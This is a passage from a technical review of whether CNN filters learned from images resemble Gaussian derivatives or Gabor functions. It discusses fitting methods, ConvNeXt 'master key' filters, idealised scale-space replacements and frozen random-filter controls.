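Another 2026 theory seems to produce edge filters without any higher-order statistics. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, approximate early training by choosing the features whose squared responses correlate most strongly with the label. For the first convolutional layer, they compute the matrix

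C = average of y · z zᵀ

over all patches z, where y is positive for one class and negative for the other. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign, become the filters. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the leading filter responded to colour. Localised contrast and edge-like filters followed, and several later ones resembled finite-difference or Laplacian filters.

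Dandi and colleagues did not test what happens without higher-order structure, but C depends only on second moments, so Gaussian noise with the same second moments in each class would give exactly the same filters. Because C is also roughly translation-invariant, its eigenvectors should be waves cut off at the edge of the patch.

In a small filter, such waves look like derivatives. For patches of three pixels in a row, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the two ends, the principal components are (1, 1.03, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1.93, 1), up to scaling. These are a blur, a first difference and almost exactly a second difference, and they result from correlations alone. Olshausen and Field made a related point about their 8×8 patches, where the first few components look oriented only because they consist of a few low frequencies.

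For 3×3 filters, a resemblance to Gaussian derivatives is therefore weak evidence for both edges in the data and the axioms. Larger filters, such as AlexNet's 11×11 ones, make it easier to distinguish a localised edge from a stripe.

### Changing the training images

If image statistics shape the filters, different images should produce different filters. Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on three artificial datasets. It learned single-pixel basis functions from images made of a few isolated bright pixels, gratings from images made of a few full-width gratings, and Gabor functions from images made of a few Gabor functions. The algorithm has no built-in preference for edges, so the edge-like shapes it learned from photographs came from the statistics of those images.

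The axioms do not refer to training images, so they would specify the same ideal filters in a world made of gratings. But they do not imply that a network trained on gratings should learn Gaussian derivatives. A defender of the axioms can argue that such a network is not a general-purpose visual system, because it never sees surfaces at different distances and angles.

Some of Torralba and Weiss's networks learned stripes rather than localised filters from photographs. Edges in the training images are therefore not enough to guarantee localised filters, and the task also has to reward the use of higher-order structure.

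### Are the axioms an explanation?

The axiomatic and learning-based accounts need not conflict, because viewing geometry also shapes the images a network learns from. Lindeberg describes the axioms as combining symmetries of the environment with requirements of internal consistency, and suggests that evolution could have adapted vision to the structure of its input. A large enough set of photographs contains much of the same variation in distance and angle, so a network trained on it might learn similar filters.

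Viewing geometry explains why a filter bank would contain similar filters at many sizes. If enlarging every training image leaves the statistics of the collection unchanged, an enlarged copy of a filter works as well as the original under an objective such as sparse coding. Olshausen and Field's basis functions do cover a range of positions, orientations and scales. Similarly, Ingrosso and Goldt's images had no preferred position, and the localised fields spread over the whole image. But this argument holds for filters of any shape.

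The shape of an individual filter needs a further explanation. Gaussian noise whose amplitude spectrum falls as 1/|ω| has the same statistics after shifting, rotating or resizing, but it has no edges. In Ingrosso and Goldt's experiments, networks trained on Gaussian images learned wave-shaped filters. Photographs contain edges because objects have boundaries, differ in brightness and hide one another. Viewing geometry determines how these edges change from one view to the next, but it does not create the differences between surfaces. The argument from tilted surfaces also leaves out the edges where one object hides another.

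The axioms that single out the Gaussian, such as the semi-group property and non-enhancement, are consistency requirements, not facts about the environment. None of the theories of learning described here derives filter shapes from them. Viewing geometry can therefore help explain the variety of filters in a network, but the axioms so far only describe the shape of each filter. They would explain it if varied viewing conditions turned out to make learned filters more Gaussian.

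Experimenters could test this by training the same network, with large first-layer filters, on three sets of images:

| Training images | If higher-order statistics determine the shapes | If viewing geometry determines them |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from many distances and angles | Localised edge filters | Localised edge filters close to Gaussian derivatives |
| The same objects from one distance and angle | Localised edge filters | Less Gaussian-like filters |
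| The first set with random phases | Stripes or other unlocalised patterns | Little change |

Randomizing the phases leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged, so the network could still learn to distinguish some classes. The second set is harder to design because even objects photographed from a fixed distance have parts of many sizes and surfaces at many angles.

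## Whether fits can separate Gaussian derivatives from Gabor functions

Experimenters usually judge whether a change of training images makes filters less like Gaussian derivatives by measuring how closely a formula fits the learned weights. For first-layer filters, researchers have mostly used Gabor functions, and the fits are often good. But a good Gabor fit is evidence against Gaussian derivatives only if the two families differ by more than the error of the fit, and they hardly differ for filters with few lobes.

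### Lobes, frequency and phase

Along its direction of differentiation, a Gaussian derivative of order m is a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial, as *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* explains for orders of any size:

g_m(x) = (−1/σ)^m · He_m(x/σ) · g(x)

He_m is the m-th Hermite polynomial, for example He₁(u) = u and He₂(u) = u² − 1. He_m has m zeros, and the filter changes sign at each one, so it has m + 1 lobes. In the perpendicular direction, the filter is a plain Gaussian.

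The response of a Gaussian derivative filter of order m and width σ to stripes of frequency ω is proportional to |ω|^m · exp(−σ²ω²/2), which peaks at ω = √m/σ. With σ = 1 pixel, a first derivative responds best to stripes that repeat every 6.3 pixels, and a second derivative to stripes that repeat every 4.4 pixels.

A Gabor function has more freedom than a Gaussian derivative. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* (2012) contrasts the Gabor function's two parameters, scale and frequency, with the Gaussian derivative's scale and order. Frequency can take any value, but order must be a whole number. A Gabor function can also have any phase, whereas a single Gaussian derivative is either even, like a bar detector, or odd, like an edge detector.

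Some modellers of the visual cortex prefer Gabor functions for this reason. *A sub-Riemannian model of the visual cortex with frequency and phase* (2019) argues that Gaussian derivatives need a different order for each frequency. This overstates the restriction, because changing σ also changes the preferred frequency, but a derivative of fixed order can't change its frequency without changing its width. *A geometric model of multi-scale orientation preference maps via Gabor functions* (2017) objects that Gaussian families leave out shifts of phase. That is true of single derivatives, but a weighted sum of a first and a second derivative has an intermediate shape, though it needs another parameter.

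The Gaussian derivative model has fewer parameters than the Gabor model, so it makes more specific predictions. In both models, more elongated receptive fields are more selective for orientation, but *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* finds that this relationship is more specific in the Gaussian derivative model.

### How closely one family imitates the other

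Michaelis and Sommer (1994), in *Basis functions for early vision*, looked for the Gabor function closest to each one-dimensional Gaussian derivative. They scaled both functions to unit energy (squared values summing to 1) and measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences. An error of ε corresponds to a correlation of 1 − ε²/2. In the table, σω is the product of the Gabor function's width and frequency, so a larger value means more stripes under the envelope.

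| Order of the derivative | σω of the Gabor function | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.5% | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 10% | 0.995 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 6% | 0.998 |

For the first derivative, the fit keeps improving as σω falls towards zero. For derivatives of order m ≥ 4, a Gabor function gives a very good match when its envelope is √2 times as wide as the derivative's Gaussian and σω = √(2m + 1). The second derivative is the hardest to match, but the mismatch is still only about 1 per cent of the energy.

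Phase separates the families less than one might expect, because a fit can also move the filter's centre. For example, a Gabor function with σω = 2.6 and a phase halfway between even and odd has a correlation of about 0.98 with an even Gabor function shifted by an eighth of a cycle.

Gaussian derivatives and Gabor functions differ more clearly in their response to uniform brightness. The even Gabor function that best matches a second derivative responds to uniform brightness about 15 per cent as strongly as to its preferred stripes, while the derivative does not respond to it. But Michaelis and Sommer note that practical applications use a corrected Gabor function for the lower even orders, which removes this difference.

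### Fits to learned filters

In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni and colleagues trained a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Its first layer proper had 64 filters of 7×7 pixels. The researchers fitted a Gabor function to each filter's 49 weights by adjusting eight parameters: two position coordinates, direction, two widths, frequency, phase and amplitude. They kept the 48 best-fitting filters, whose average correlation with the fitted functions was 92.61 per cent.

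Bertoni and colleagues note that some filters had more complex shapes, neither Gaussian-like nor Gabor-like. If the 16 filters they left out had an average correlation of, say, 70 per cent, the average for the whole layer would be 87 per cent.

They did not fit Gaussian derivatives to the same 48 filters, so the result does not show which family fits better. A correlation of 0.926 leaves about 14 per cent of a filter's variance unexplained, far more than the 1 per cent that separates a second derivative from its nearest Gabor function. If a learned filter has this correlation with that Gabor function, its correlation with the second derivative must lie between about 0.88 and 0.96 (correlations can be treated as cosines of angles), so the derivative could fit better or worse.

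The same network provided one fit from the Gaussian family. Each image passed through an extra layer with a single 11×11 filter before reaching the 64 filters. The Laplacian of the Gaussian matched this filter with a correlation of 93.67 per cent, although the fit adjusted only σ. This match is slightly better and uses far fewer parameters, but it is for a different, round filter.

In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in the convolutional layers of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. They concluded that such functions describe the filters well at all depths. However, all the filters in VGG16 are 3×3, and those in ResNet50 are 3×3 or 1×1 after the first layer. The function has at least four adjustable numbers (an amplitude, a width and two components of frequency), so a small error in fitting nine weights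 means little unless it is compared with the error for random weights.

Hadji and Wildes also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on image statistics or the scale-space axioms. A convolution changes only the strength and phase of a sine wave, so sine waves are the natural components for a convolutional layer. Because filters are small, the waves need a window, and a Gaussian window gives a Gabor function. This explains why such filters are convenient, but not why gradient descent should find them. It also doesn't explain why Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected network learned localised fields, or why the training task determined whether stripes or localised filters emerged in Torralba and Weiss's experiments.

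Other studies have set looser standards. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* counted a unit as a possible simple cell if its correlation with a fitted Gabor function exceeded 0.4. A fit at that threshold leaves 84 per cent of the variance unexplained. By chance, a linear model with eight coefficients would explain on average 8/49, or about 16 per cent, of the variance in a 7×7 array of random numbers, and less in a larger array.

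In *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pearce, Foong and Brintrup (2020) relied on visual similarity. They used random Gabor functions as initial weights and noted that these closely resembled learned filters. But they chose envelope widths between 2 and 10 pixels, and their experiments used 5×5 filters. At most of these widths the envelope is fairly flat across the filter, so many of the functions are little more than stripes cut off at the border. If these look like learned filters, people cannot reliably tell a Gabor function from a plain wave by eye, let alone from a Gaussian derivative.

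Replacement experiments do not distinguish the two families either, because they also succeed with Gabor functions. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* replaced up to the first three layers of several networks with learnable Gabor functions and kept test accuracy high.

### Fits to cells in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have argued about the two families for longer, but they too have made few direct comparisons. Lindeberg's 2017 paper cites Stork and Wilson, who argued that other functions, including Gaussian derivatives, often fit measurements of vision better than Gabor functions do. Stork and Wilson also made a theoretical argument about which functions are best localised in both position and frequency, but Michaelis and Sommer report that critics rightly found errors in it, including a confusion of Gaussian derivatives with a related family. These errors do not affect the claim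 about fits, which needs a separate test on modern recordings.

In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) fitted Gabor functions to the receptive fields of 70 macaque simple cells. He excluded 37 other measurements because the eyes might have moved. The fits were good, and two of their details are consistent with Gaussian derivatives.

The cells' receptive fields had few lobes. For at least half of the cells, σω was below about 2.7, close to the value for a third derivative. This agrees with Young's finding that derivatives up to the fourth order are enough. The filters that independent component analysis and sparse coding learned from photographs had more lobes than the real cells, and few of them were broadly tuned for orientation. Ringach cautions that this difference may depend on how the photographs were prepared.

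The other is phase, which in the macaque cells clustered around even and odd symmetry, as Gaussian derivatives require and Gabor functions do not. However, earlier studies of cats had found phases spread evenly, which Ringach suggests could be due to noisier measurements or a difference between species. The macaque sample also left out cells whose phase drifted during the response, and round fields are even in any case. The clustering is modest evidence for the derivative model, which Ringach did not fit to the cells.

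De and Horwitz (2020), in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, fit Gabor functions and differences of Gaussians to the same double-opponent cells, which compare colours between neighbouring areas. A Gabor function described most of these cells better than a concentric difference of Gaussians, which subtracts a broad Gaussian from a narrow one with the same centre. When the two Gaussians could have different centres, the model fit nearly as well as the Gabor function. For simple cells, the Gabor function's advantage over the concentric model was slightly more decisive.

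This comparison does not rule out directional derivatives of Gaussians. A concentric difference of Gaussians resembles the Laplacian, so it is a poor model of any edge detector. But subtracting two equal Gaussians with slightly different centres gives almost exactly a first derivative. This shifted model performed well, which suggests that directional derivatives would have been competitive. Parker, Hawken and Blakemore (1987) had already proposed combinations of differences of Gaussians for the monkey cortex, so comparing only Gabor functions and derivatives would leave out a plausible third family.

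Lindeberg's *Direction and speed selectivity properties for spatio-temporal receptive fields* leaves a comparison with the predictions of Gabor-type models to future work.

### When a fit is automatic

A weighted sum of enough derivatives can match any filter, so a good fit of that kind is automatic. For 3×3 filters, three one-dimensional kernels are enough:

[1, 2, 1], [−1, 0, 1] and [1, −2, 1]

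They are a blur, a first difference and a second difference. No one of them is a weighted sum of the other two, so together they can produce any row of three numbers. For instance,

[1, 0, 0] = ¼ [1, 2, 1] − ½ [−1, 0, 1] + ¼ [1, −2, 1]

Applying one of the three kernels horizontally and one vertically gives nine 3×3 products, and every 3×3 filter is a weighted sum of these. Even a filter that copies the top-left pixel is an exact weighted sum of all nine. So a network's 3×3 filters are combinations of discrete Gaussian derivatives even before training starts.

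It would be more informative to find that the six products of total order 2 or less explain most of the variance of the weights. But six of nine patterns explain two thirds of the variance of random weights on average, and correlations between neighbouring pixels alone favour similar patterns.

Larger filters allow a stricter test. In the continuous case, Gaussian derivatives of all orders at one scale are complete, meaning their weighted sums can approximate any filter with finite energy as closely as we like. In two dimensions, there are (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 derivatives of order N or lower. The table shows how much of a random 7×7 filter these derivatives reproduce on average when their scale and centre are fixed.

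| Highest order N | Number of functions | Share of random variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6% |
| 2 | 6 | 12% |
| 3 | 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 15 | 31% |
| 6 | 28 | 57% |
| 9 | 55 | 88% |
| 12 | 91 | 100% |

The number of functions first exceeds the number of weights, 49, at N = 9, but some of the functions are redundant on a 7×7 grid, so fitting every filter exactly requires order 12. Choosing the scale and centre separately for each filter would raise the percentages.

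Flexibility also matters in Gaussian derivative networks, where every filter is by design a sum of Gaussian derivatives. *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2024) reports more complex filter shapes when the sums include third derivatives than when they stop at the second order. Some of the learned filters look like directional derivatives or the Laplacian. Since the network can only learn filters from this family, these results show which of them training tends to produce, not whether an unconstrained network would learn Gaussian derivatives.

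### A fair test

A fair test needs a limit on orders and parameters, and it also needs predictions of weights that were not used to choose the model. For 7×7 filters, researchers could set the limit at order 2 in advance, which gives six functions. They would choose one shared scale using half of the filters, then describe each remaining filter with six coefficients. Every rival model would also get six functions and six coefficients.

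| Rival set of six functions | What it would mean if Gaussian derivatives had a smaller error |
|---|---|
| Random patterns | The filters have some regular structure |
| Lowest-frequency cosines | The filters are more than smooth |
| Leading principal components of image patches | Pixel correlations alone do not give the best description |
| A Gaussian, two odd and three even Gabor functions | The derivative shape fits better than stripes under an envelope |

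The comparison should include the six leading principal components of the first half of the filters as a benchmark. These are the best six functions for that half, so they indicate how much error any fixed set of six must leave on the other half. If the Gaussian derivatives and the cosines both came close to this benchmark, the result would show only that the filters are smooth.

Gabor functions have a shared frequency as well as a shared scale, so a fair comparison has to account for the extra setting. Researchers could fix σω in advance or give the derivatives an extra setting too, such as separate scales for first and second derivatives. When researchers fit a single function to each filter, a Gabor function has eight parameters and an elongated Gaussian derivative has six plus a choice of order. They could then hide ten of the filter's 49 weights, fit the rest and compare the errors on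 the hidden ones, because an unnecessary parameter tends to make those predictions worse.

The report should give the error for every filter, along with the errors for untrained filters and for random arrays with the same average smoothness. If researchers leave out inactive filters, they should use a rule that does not depend on the fit, such as a minimum total energy.

The difference between the families is small but should be measurable. Suppose a Gabor function leaves 14 per cent of a unit-energy filter's energy unexplained, and this remainder is random and spread evenly over the other 41 dimensions. The remainder would typically be about 0.06 along the direction that separates a second derivative from its nearest Gabor function, and the two functions are 0.10 apart. One filter would be only weak evidence, but a few dozen of the same type would be enough to distinguish the families. Real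 remainders are probably smooth and similar from filter to filter, so the test would need more filters, preferably from networks trained separately.

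## Replacing learned depthwise filters with eight idealised filters

A fit measures how closely a formula matches a filter's weights, but not whether the remaining error affects the network's performance. Replacement experiments test this. The most thorough ones use ConvNeXt and its successor ConvNeXtV2, whose 7×7 depthwise filters are large enough to have a recognisable shape. Researchers first sorted the filters into groups, then moved them between networks, reduced them to eight, and finally replaced those eight with formulas from scale-space theory.

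### Sorting a million filters

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million 5×5 depthwise filters and over a million 7×7 ones from many networks trained on ImageNet. They subtracted the mean from each filter's weights and scaled the result to unit length, so that filters with the same pattern but different strengths became identical.

They then trained an autoencoder, whose encoder compressed the 49 weights of a 7×7 filter into a single number between 0 and 1 and whose decoder reconstructed the weights from that number. As the number rises from 0 to 1, the decoder's output changes gradually from one pattern into another, so all its possible outputs lie on one curve through the space of filters. The researchers looked at 500 points along this curve and labelled ten stretches by hand as spots with a contrasting surround, first and second derivatives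 of such spots, or crosses.

To classify a filter, they compared it with 10,000 points on the curve and gave it the label of the closest one, provided that the correlation was above 0.7. They summarise the result as over 95 per cent of filters classified for ConvNeXtV2 and over 90 per cent for ConvNeXt, but the share varies between networks:

| Network | Filters classified |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 97.3% |
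| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 56.6% |

These shares are far above chance. Fewer than one in a thousand random 7×7 filters would correlate above 0.7 with any of the 10,000 points. The threshold is still lenient, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves half of a filter's variance unexplained.

The classification also does not test whether filters fit a Gaussian formula, because the curve comes from the learned filters. A filter passes if it resembles any pattern on the curve, including a cross. Babaiee and colleagues did not settle on a formula for the crosses. The sum of a vertical and a horizontal Gaussian ridge, exp(−x²/2σ²) + exp(−y²/2σ²), comes close, but the learned crosses have a stronger centre. In ConvNeXtV2 the crosses become more common with depth and dominate the last layer, so "Gaussian-related"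 describes the early layers better than the last one.

### Moving frozen filters between networks

If networks converge on the same filters, those from one network should work in another. In the transfer experiment with man-made and natural objects, accuracy did not fall even when Babaiee and colleagues took only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network.

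They also trained a small version, ConvNeXt Femto, on six datasets. For each pair of datasets, they froze the depthwise filters learned on one and trained the remaining weights on the other. As a baseline, they froze filters that an earlier network had learned on the same dataset. Some of the results were:

| Source of the frozen filters | Training images in the source | Accuracy on food | Accuracy on pets |
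|---|---|---|---|
| Food photographs | 75,000 | 87.3% | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 50,000 | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Pet photographs | 4,000 | 78.2% | 52.4% |
| Flower photographs | 2,000 | 79.1% | 45.2% |

Filters learned from sketches worked better for recognising pets than filters learned from pets. The number of source images seems to matter more than their subject, although filters from ImageNet, by far the largest source, gave only 56.0 per cent accuracy on pets. Filters can also be transferred between architectures. A ConvNeXt using filters from a HorNet trained on food reached 55.5 per cent on pets, again better than the baseline.

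These results support the idea that depthwise filters are general, but general filters need not be Gaussian derivatives. The food column also gives reason to doubt that arbitrary filters would work as long as the other weights adapt. Frozen filters from the pet photographs lowered the food score by 9 points, even after the rest of the network was trained.

### From thousands of filters to eight

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, asked how few patterns a trained network needs. They again trained an autoencoder with a one-number code, then took 50 evenly spaced points on its curve as candidates. They replaced each learned filter y with the closest version of any candidate f, allowing for a change of strength and a constant offset:

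y ≈ a · f + b

Once f has zero mean and unit length, the best strength a is the sum of the products f_i · y_i over all 49 weights, and the best b is the mean of y. For example, take a learned row of weights (1, 8, 3) and the candidate (−1, 2, −1). Without rescaling the candidate to unit length, the best fit is a = 2 and b = 4, which gives (2, 8, 2). The middle weight is right, and each outer weight is off by 1.

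The substitution keeps the candidate's pattern but is slightly more flexible than using the eight filters alone. Adding b to every weight adds a multiple of the channel's average over the 7×7 window, and this average varies across the image. Each replacement is therefore a mixture of one candidate and a flat square blur.

The researchers chose among the 50 candidates with a greedy search on ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. At each step, they measured the network's accuracy without each remaining candidate and discarded the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, until none remained. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates were left and fell sharply with fewer than eight. They then kept the best ten, added four new candidates from the curve near each, and searched again to get the eight master key filters.

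The following accuracies are for ImageNet, with every depthwise filter replaced and no retraining:

| Patterns available | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ConvNeXtV2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learned filters | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced candidates | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 25 evenly spaced candidates | 66.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| 10 evenly spaced candidates | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
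| 8 master key filters | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random filters | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

ConvNeXtV2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise filters and lost 6.3 points when they were reduced to eight patterns. The Huge version has 49,632 and lost only 3.5 points. The search used only the Tiny network, so the results for Huge and HorNet are a fair test of whether the eight patterns generalise.

The comparison with random filters is a much easier test. The best of eight random patterns would on average capture only about 7 per cent of a learned filter's variance, so a network that could not adapt to them was bound to fail. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1 per cent accuracy. Ten evenly spaced candidates did hardly better in the ConvNeXtV2 networks, even though they came from the autoencoder's own curve. Near-zero accuracy therefore shows how sensitive a trained network is to the wrong filters,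 but not that only Gaussian derivatives would work. A comparison with eight well-chosen Gabor functions would have been a harder test.

### Formulas for the eight filters

The master key filters are still learned patterns, with irregular weights. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced them with formulas built from T(m, n), the product of a horizontal and a vertical discrete analogue of the Gaussian kernel. Here m and n count pixels to the right and upwards from the centre:

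| Filter | Idealised formula | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T(m, n+1) − T(m, n) | One-sided vertical difference |
| 2 | T(m, n) − T(m−1, n) | One-sided horizontal difference |
| 3 | T(m, n) − T(m, n−1) | One-sided vertical difference |
| 4 | T(m+1, n) − T(m, n) | One-sided horizontal difference |
| 5 | [T(m+1, n) − T(m−1, n)] / 2 | Centred horizontal difference |
| 6 | [T(m, n+1) − T(m, n−1)] / 2 | Centred vertical difference |
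| 7 | δ(m, n) − γ∇²T(m, n) | Sharpening |
| 8 | T(m, n) | Blurring |

In the formula for Filter 7, δ is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, ∇² is the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the centre, and γ sets the strength of the sharpening. Filters 1 to 4 are first derivatives centred half a pixel away from the middle of the grid. Filter 7 has one scale and γ, and every other filter has a horizontal and a vertical scale, so 16 numbers describe the eight filters' 392 weights.

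The scales still have to come from the learned filters. Lindeberg and colleagues found that matching the filters' spatial spread worked better than norm fitting, which chooses the scales that minimise either the absolute or the squared differences between idealised and learned weights.

Spatial spread measures how far a filter's weights extend from their average position. In one dimension, with filter weights h(m) and a window w(m), it is

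V = Σ m² |h(m)| w(m) / Σ |h(m)| w(m) − M²

where M is the average position, calculated with the same weighting. The absolute values stop positive and negative lobes from cancelling. The window reduces the influence of small irregular weights near the border, which would otherwise make the filter seem too wide. Without it, a stray weight 3 pixels from the centre would contribute nine times as much to the sum as an equal weight 1 pixel away.

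Method B chooses the scales that give the idealised filter the same V as the learned one, calculating both values on the pixel grid. Method A uses the formula for a continuous Gaussian, which is less accurate for filters this small. The researchers always used norm fitting for Filter 7, which has the extra parameter γ.

Lindeberg and colleagues put each set of idealised filters into the trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, again using the a · f + b substitution and no retraining:

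| How the scales were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Method B: spatial spread on the pixel grid | 65.70% |
| Method A: spatial spread from the continuous formula | 63.96% |
| Squared differences, one scale per filter | 63.80% |
| Absolute differences, two scales per filter | 62.70% |
| Squared differences, two scales per filter | 62.33% |
| Absolute differences, one scale per filter | 60.97% |

A closer fit to the weights did not always give a better network. When the fit was measured by squared differences, using two scales per filter instead of one could not make it worse, yet accuracy was 1.5 points lower. One possible reason is that Lindeberg and colleagues fixed the strength of each learned filter before fitting the scales, but each filter in the network was then given a new strength and offset during the substitution.

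Even with Method B, idealising the eight filters lowered accuracy by 11 points, from 76.7 to 65.7 per cent, compared with the 6.3 points lost by reducing thousands of filters to eight. In the published weights, the correlation between learned and idealised filters is about 0.84 for Filter 1, between 0.90 and 0.95 for Filters 2 to 6, and above 0.99 for Filters 7 and 8. The formula for Filter 1 therefore leaves about 30 per cent of that filter's variance unexplained, and such errors can build up over the network's 18 blocks.

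The near-perfect match for Filter 7 is also weaker evidence for a Gaussian than it looks. Almost all of that filter's energy is in its central weight, so a filter that copies the central pixel also has a correlation of about 0.99 with it. Filter 8 is better evidence. Once the constant background is removed, the four weights nearest the centre are about 0.20 times the central weight and the diagonal neighbours about 0.02 times, compared with 0.18 and 0.03 from the formula. A filter that copies the central pixel would have a correlation of only about 0.93 with Filter 8.

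### Training around frozen filters

The results change when the rest of the network can adapt. Babaiee and colleagues fixed the depthwise filters to the eight master key patterns, left a bias for each one trainable, and trained the networks for the usual 300 passes through ImageNet. In single runs, ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for the ordinary version, and HorNet Tiny reached 81.8 per cent, compared with 82.3.

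Lindeberg and colleagues repeated the experiment on ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with the Method B filters and trained each version three times:

| Depthwise filters | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in the usual way | 82.79% | 0.09 |
| Eight master key filters, frozen | 82.70% | 0.02 |
| Eight idealised filters, frozen | 82.55% | 0.03 |
| Eight idealised shapes with learned scales | 82.61% | 0.06 |

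The accuracy loss from idealisation had shrunk from 11 points to 0.15. The network with idealised filters was 0.25 points less accurate than the ordinary network, a difference of about 125 of the 50,000 test images. This difference is larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real, but it has little practical importance.

Learning the scales gained 0.06 points, about as much as the results varied from run to run. This version also used a sampled Gaussian, because the software could not train the scales of the discrete kernel. The gain is too small to show that the scales from Method B were wrong or that sampling did harm.

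The idealised filters can therefore replace the learned ones. But the depthwise filters contain only about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights, so retraining could adjust the many remaining weights to suit the new filters. Accuracy before retraining is a better measure of how closely the formulas match the original network, and by that measure they leave out a lot.

Learned filters also helped the idealised network in two ways. Lindeberg and colleagues first matched each of the 6,624 depthwise filters in a fully trained ConvNeXtV2 Tiny to its closest idealised filter. They used the same assignment in the new network, so the network did not have to learn where to blur and where to take differences. Of the assigned filters, 63 per cent are blurs, 14 per cent are sharpening filters and 23 per cent are first differences.

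This help was probably minor, since Babaiee and colleagues lost little accuracy when they shuffled learned filters across layers. But shuffling keeps the overall proportions of the filter types, so it does not show that a network could also do without information about those proportions.

The other form of help, pretraining, is harder to dismiss. All the remaining weights started from a network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Its depthwise filters were free to change during pretraining, so the pointwise weights had adapted to learned filters before the idealised ones replaced them. Babaiee and colleagues report that the same pretraining raised the accuracy of the ordinary Tiny network from 82.5 to 82.9 per cent, a larger gain than the 0.25-point difference between learned and idealised filters. Training the idealised network from random weights would show how much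 of its accuracy depends on pretraining.

On small datasets, fixed filters can even be an advantage. With ConvNeXt Femto, Babaiee and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of frozen filters:

| Dataset | Training images | Ordinary training | Filters from ImageNet | Eight master key filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 36.3% | 56.0% | 66.4% |
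| Flowers | 2,040 | 66.0% | 73.2% | 77.7% |

A few thousand images are probably too few to learn good spatial filters along with everything else, so supplying the filters helps. More surprisingly, eight patterns did better than the full set of filters learned on ImageNet. Perhaps the autoencoder removed irregularities that were useless for the new task. But the comparison does not include any other small set of smooth filters, so the benefit may not depend on these particular shapes.

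### Would other frozen filters do as well?

Neither Babaiee and colleagues nor Lindeberg and colleagues report training a ConvNeXt with frozen random filters. If random filters also reached 82 per cent, the success of the idealised ones would be weak evidence that the Gaussian derivative form matters.

Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper ran this control on other architectures in *The Power of Linear Combinations*. They froze every spatial filter at its random starting weights and trained everything else on ImageNet. Six networks, including two depthwise-separable MobileNets, lost between 3.2 and 8.2 points, while ResNet-18 lost 35.3 points.

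Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the difference to the pointwise layers that follow the spatial filters in the six networks but not in ResNet-18. If several filters act on the same input, a weighted sum of their outputs is the same as the output of one filter whose weights are the weighted sum of theirs. Nine random 3×3 filters are almost always enough to build any 3×3 filter in this way. A variant of ResNet-18 with random filters reached 37.9 per cent accuracy. With 64 times as many random filters and a pointwise layer directly after them, accuracy rose to 72.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the ordinary network.

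Random filters should be harder to compensate for in ConvNeXt. A 7×7 filter has 49 weights, so building an arbitrary one takes 49 random filters, compared with nine for a 3×3 filter. Each depthwise filter also acts on a different channel, as Lindeberg and colleagues point out, so the pointwise layer does not directly combine the outputs of several filters applied to the same input. The network could compensate for this only by putting similar content into many channels.

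In Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments on CIFAR-10, random filters performed worse relative to learned filters as filter size increased. They found that large learned filters vary mostly near the centre, while their outer weights stay nearly constant. Random filters and their weighted sums vary equally everywhere, so the sums never became as sharp as the learned filters.

The idealised filters lower the ConvNeXt's accuracy by only 0.25 points, which is a real advantage if frozen random filters would lower it by at least 3 points, as they did in the other networks. That assumption is inferred from different architectures and training procedures, but it agrees with the transfer experiments, in which a ConvNeXt could not compensate for frozen filters learned from a small dataset.

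But the advantage might come from something simpler than the shape of a Gaussian derivative. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, studied how filter weights vary together in trained ConvNeXt and ConvMixer networks. They found similar patterns across architectures and datasets. Most filters have their largest weights near the centre, and neighbouring weights are correlated.

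Trockman and colleagues used these two regularities to construct covariance matrices from scratch, with settings that depend on the layer's depth, and drew random starting filters from them. Networks that started from these filters did much better than networks initialised with previous methods. The researchers report that large filters benefited most. The construction uses Gaussian functions only to specify how the weights vary together, so individual filters don't have to be derivatives of Gaussians.

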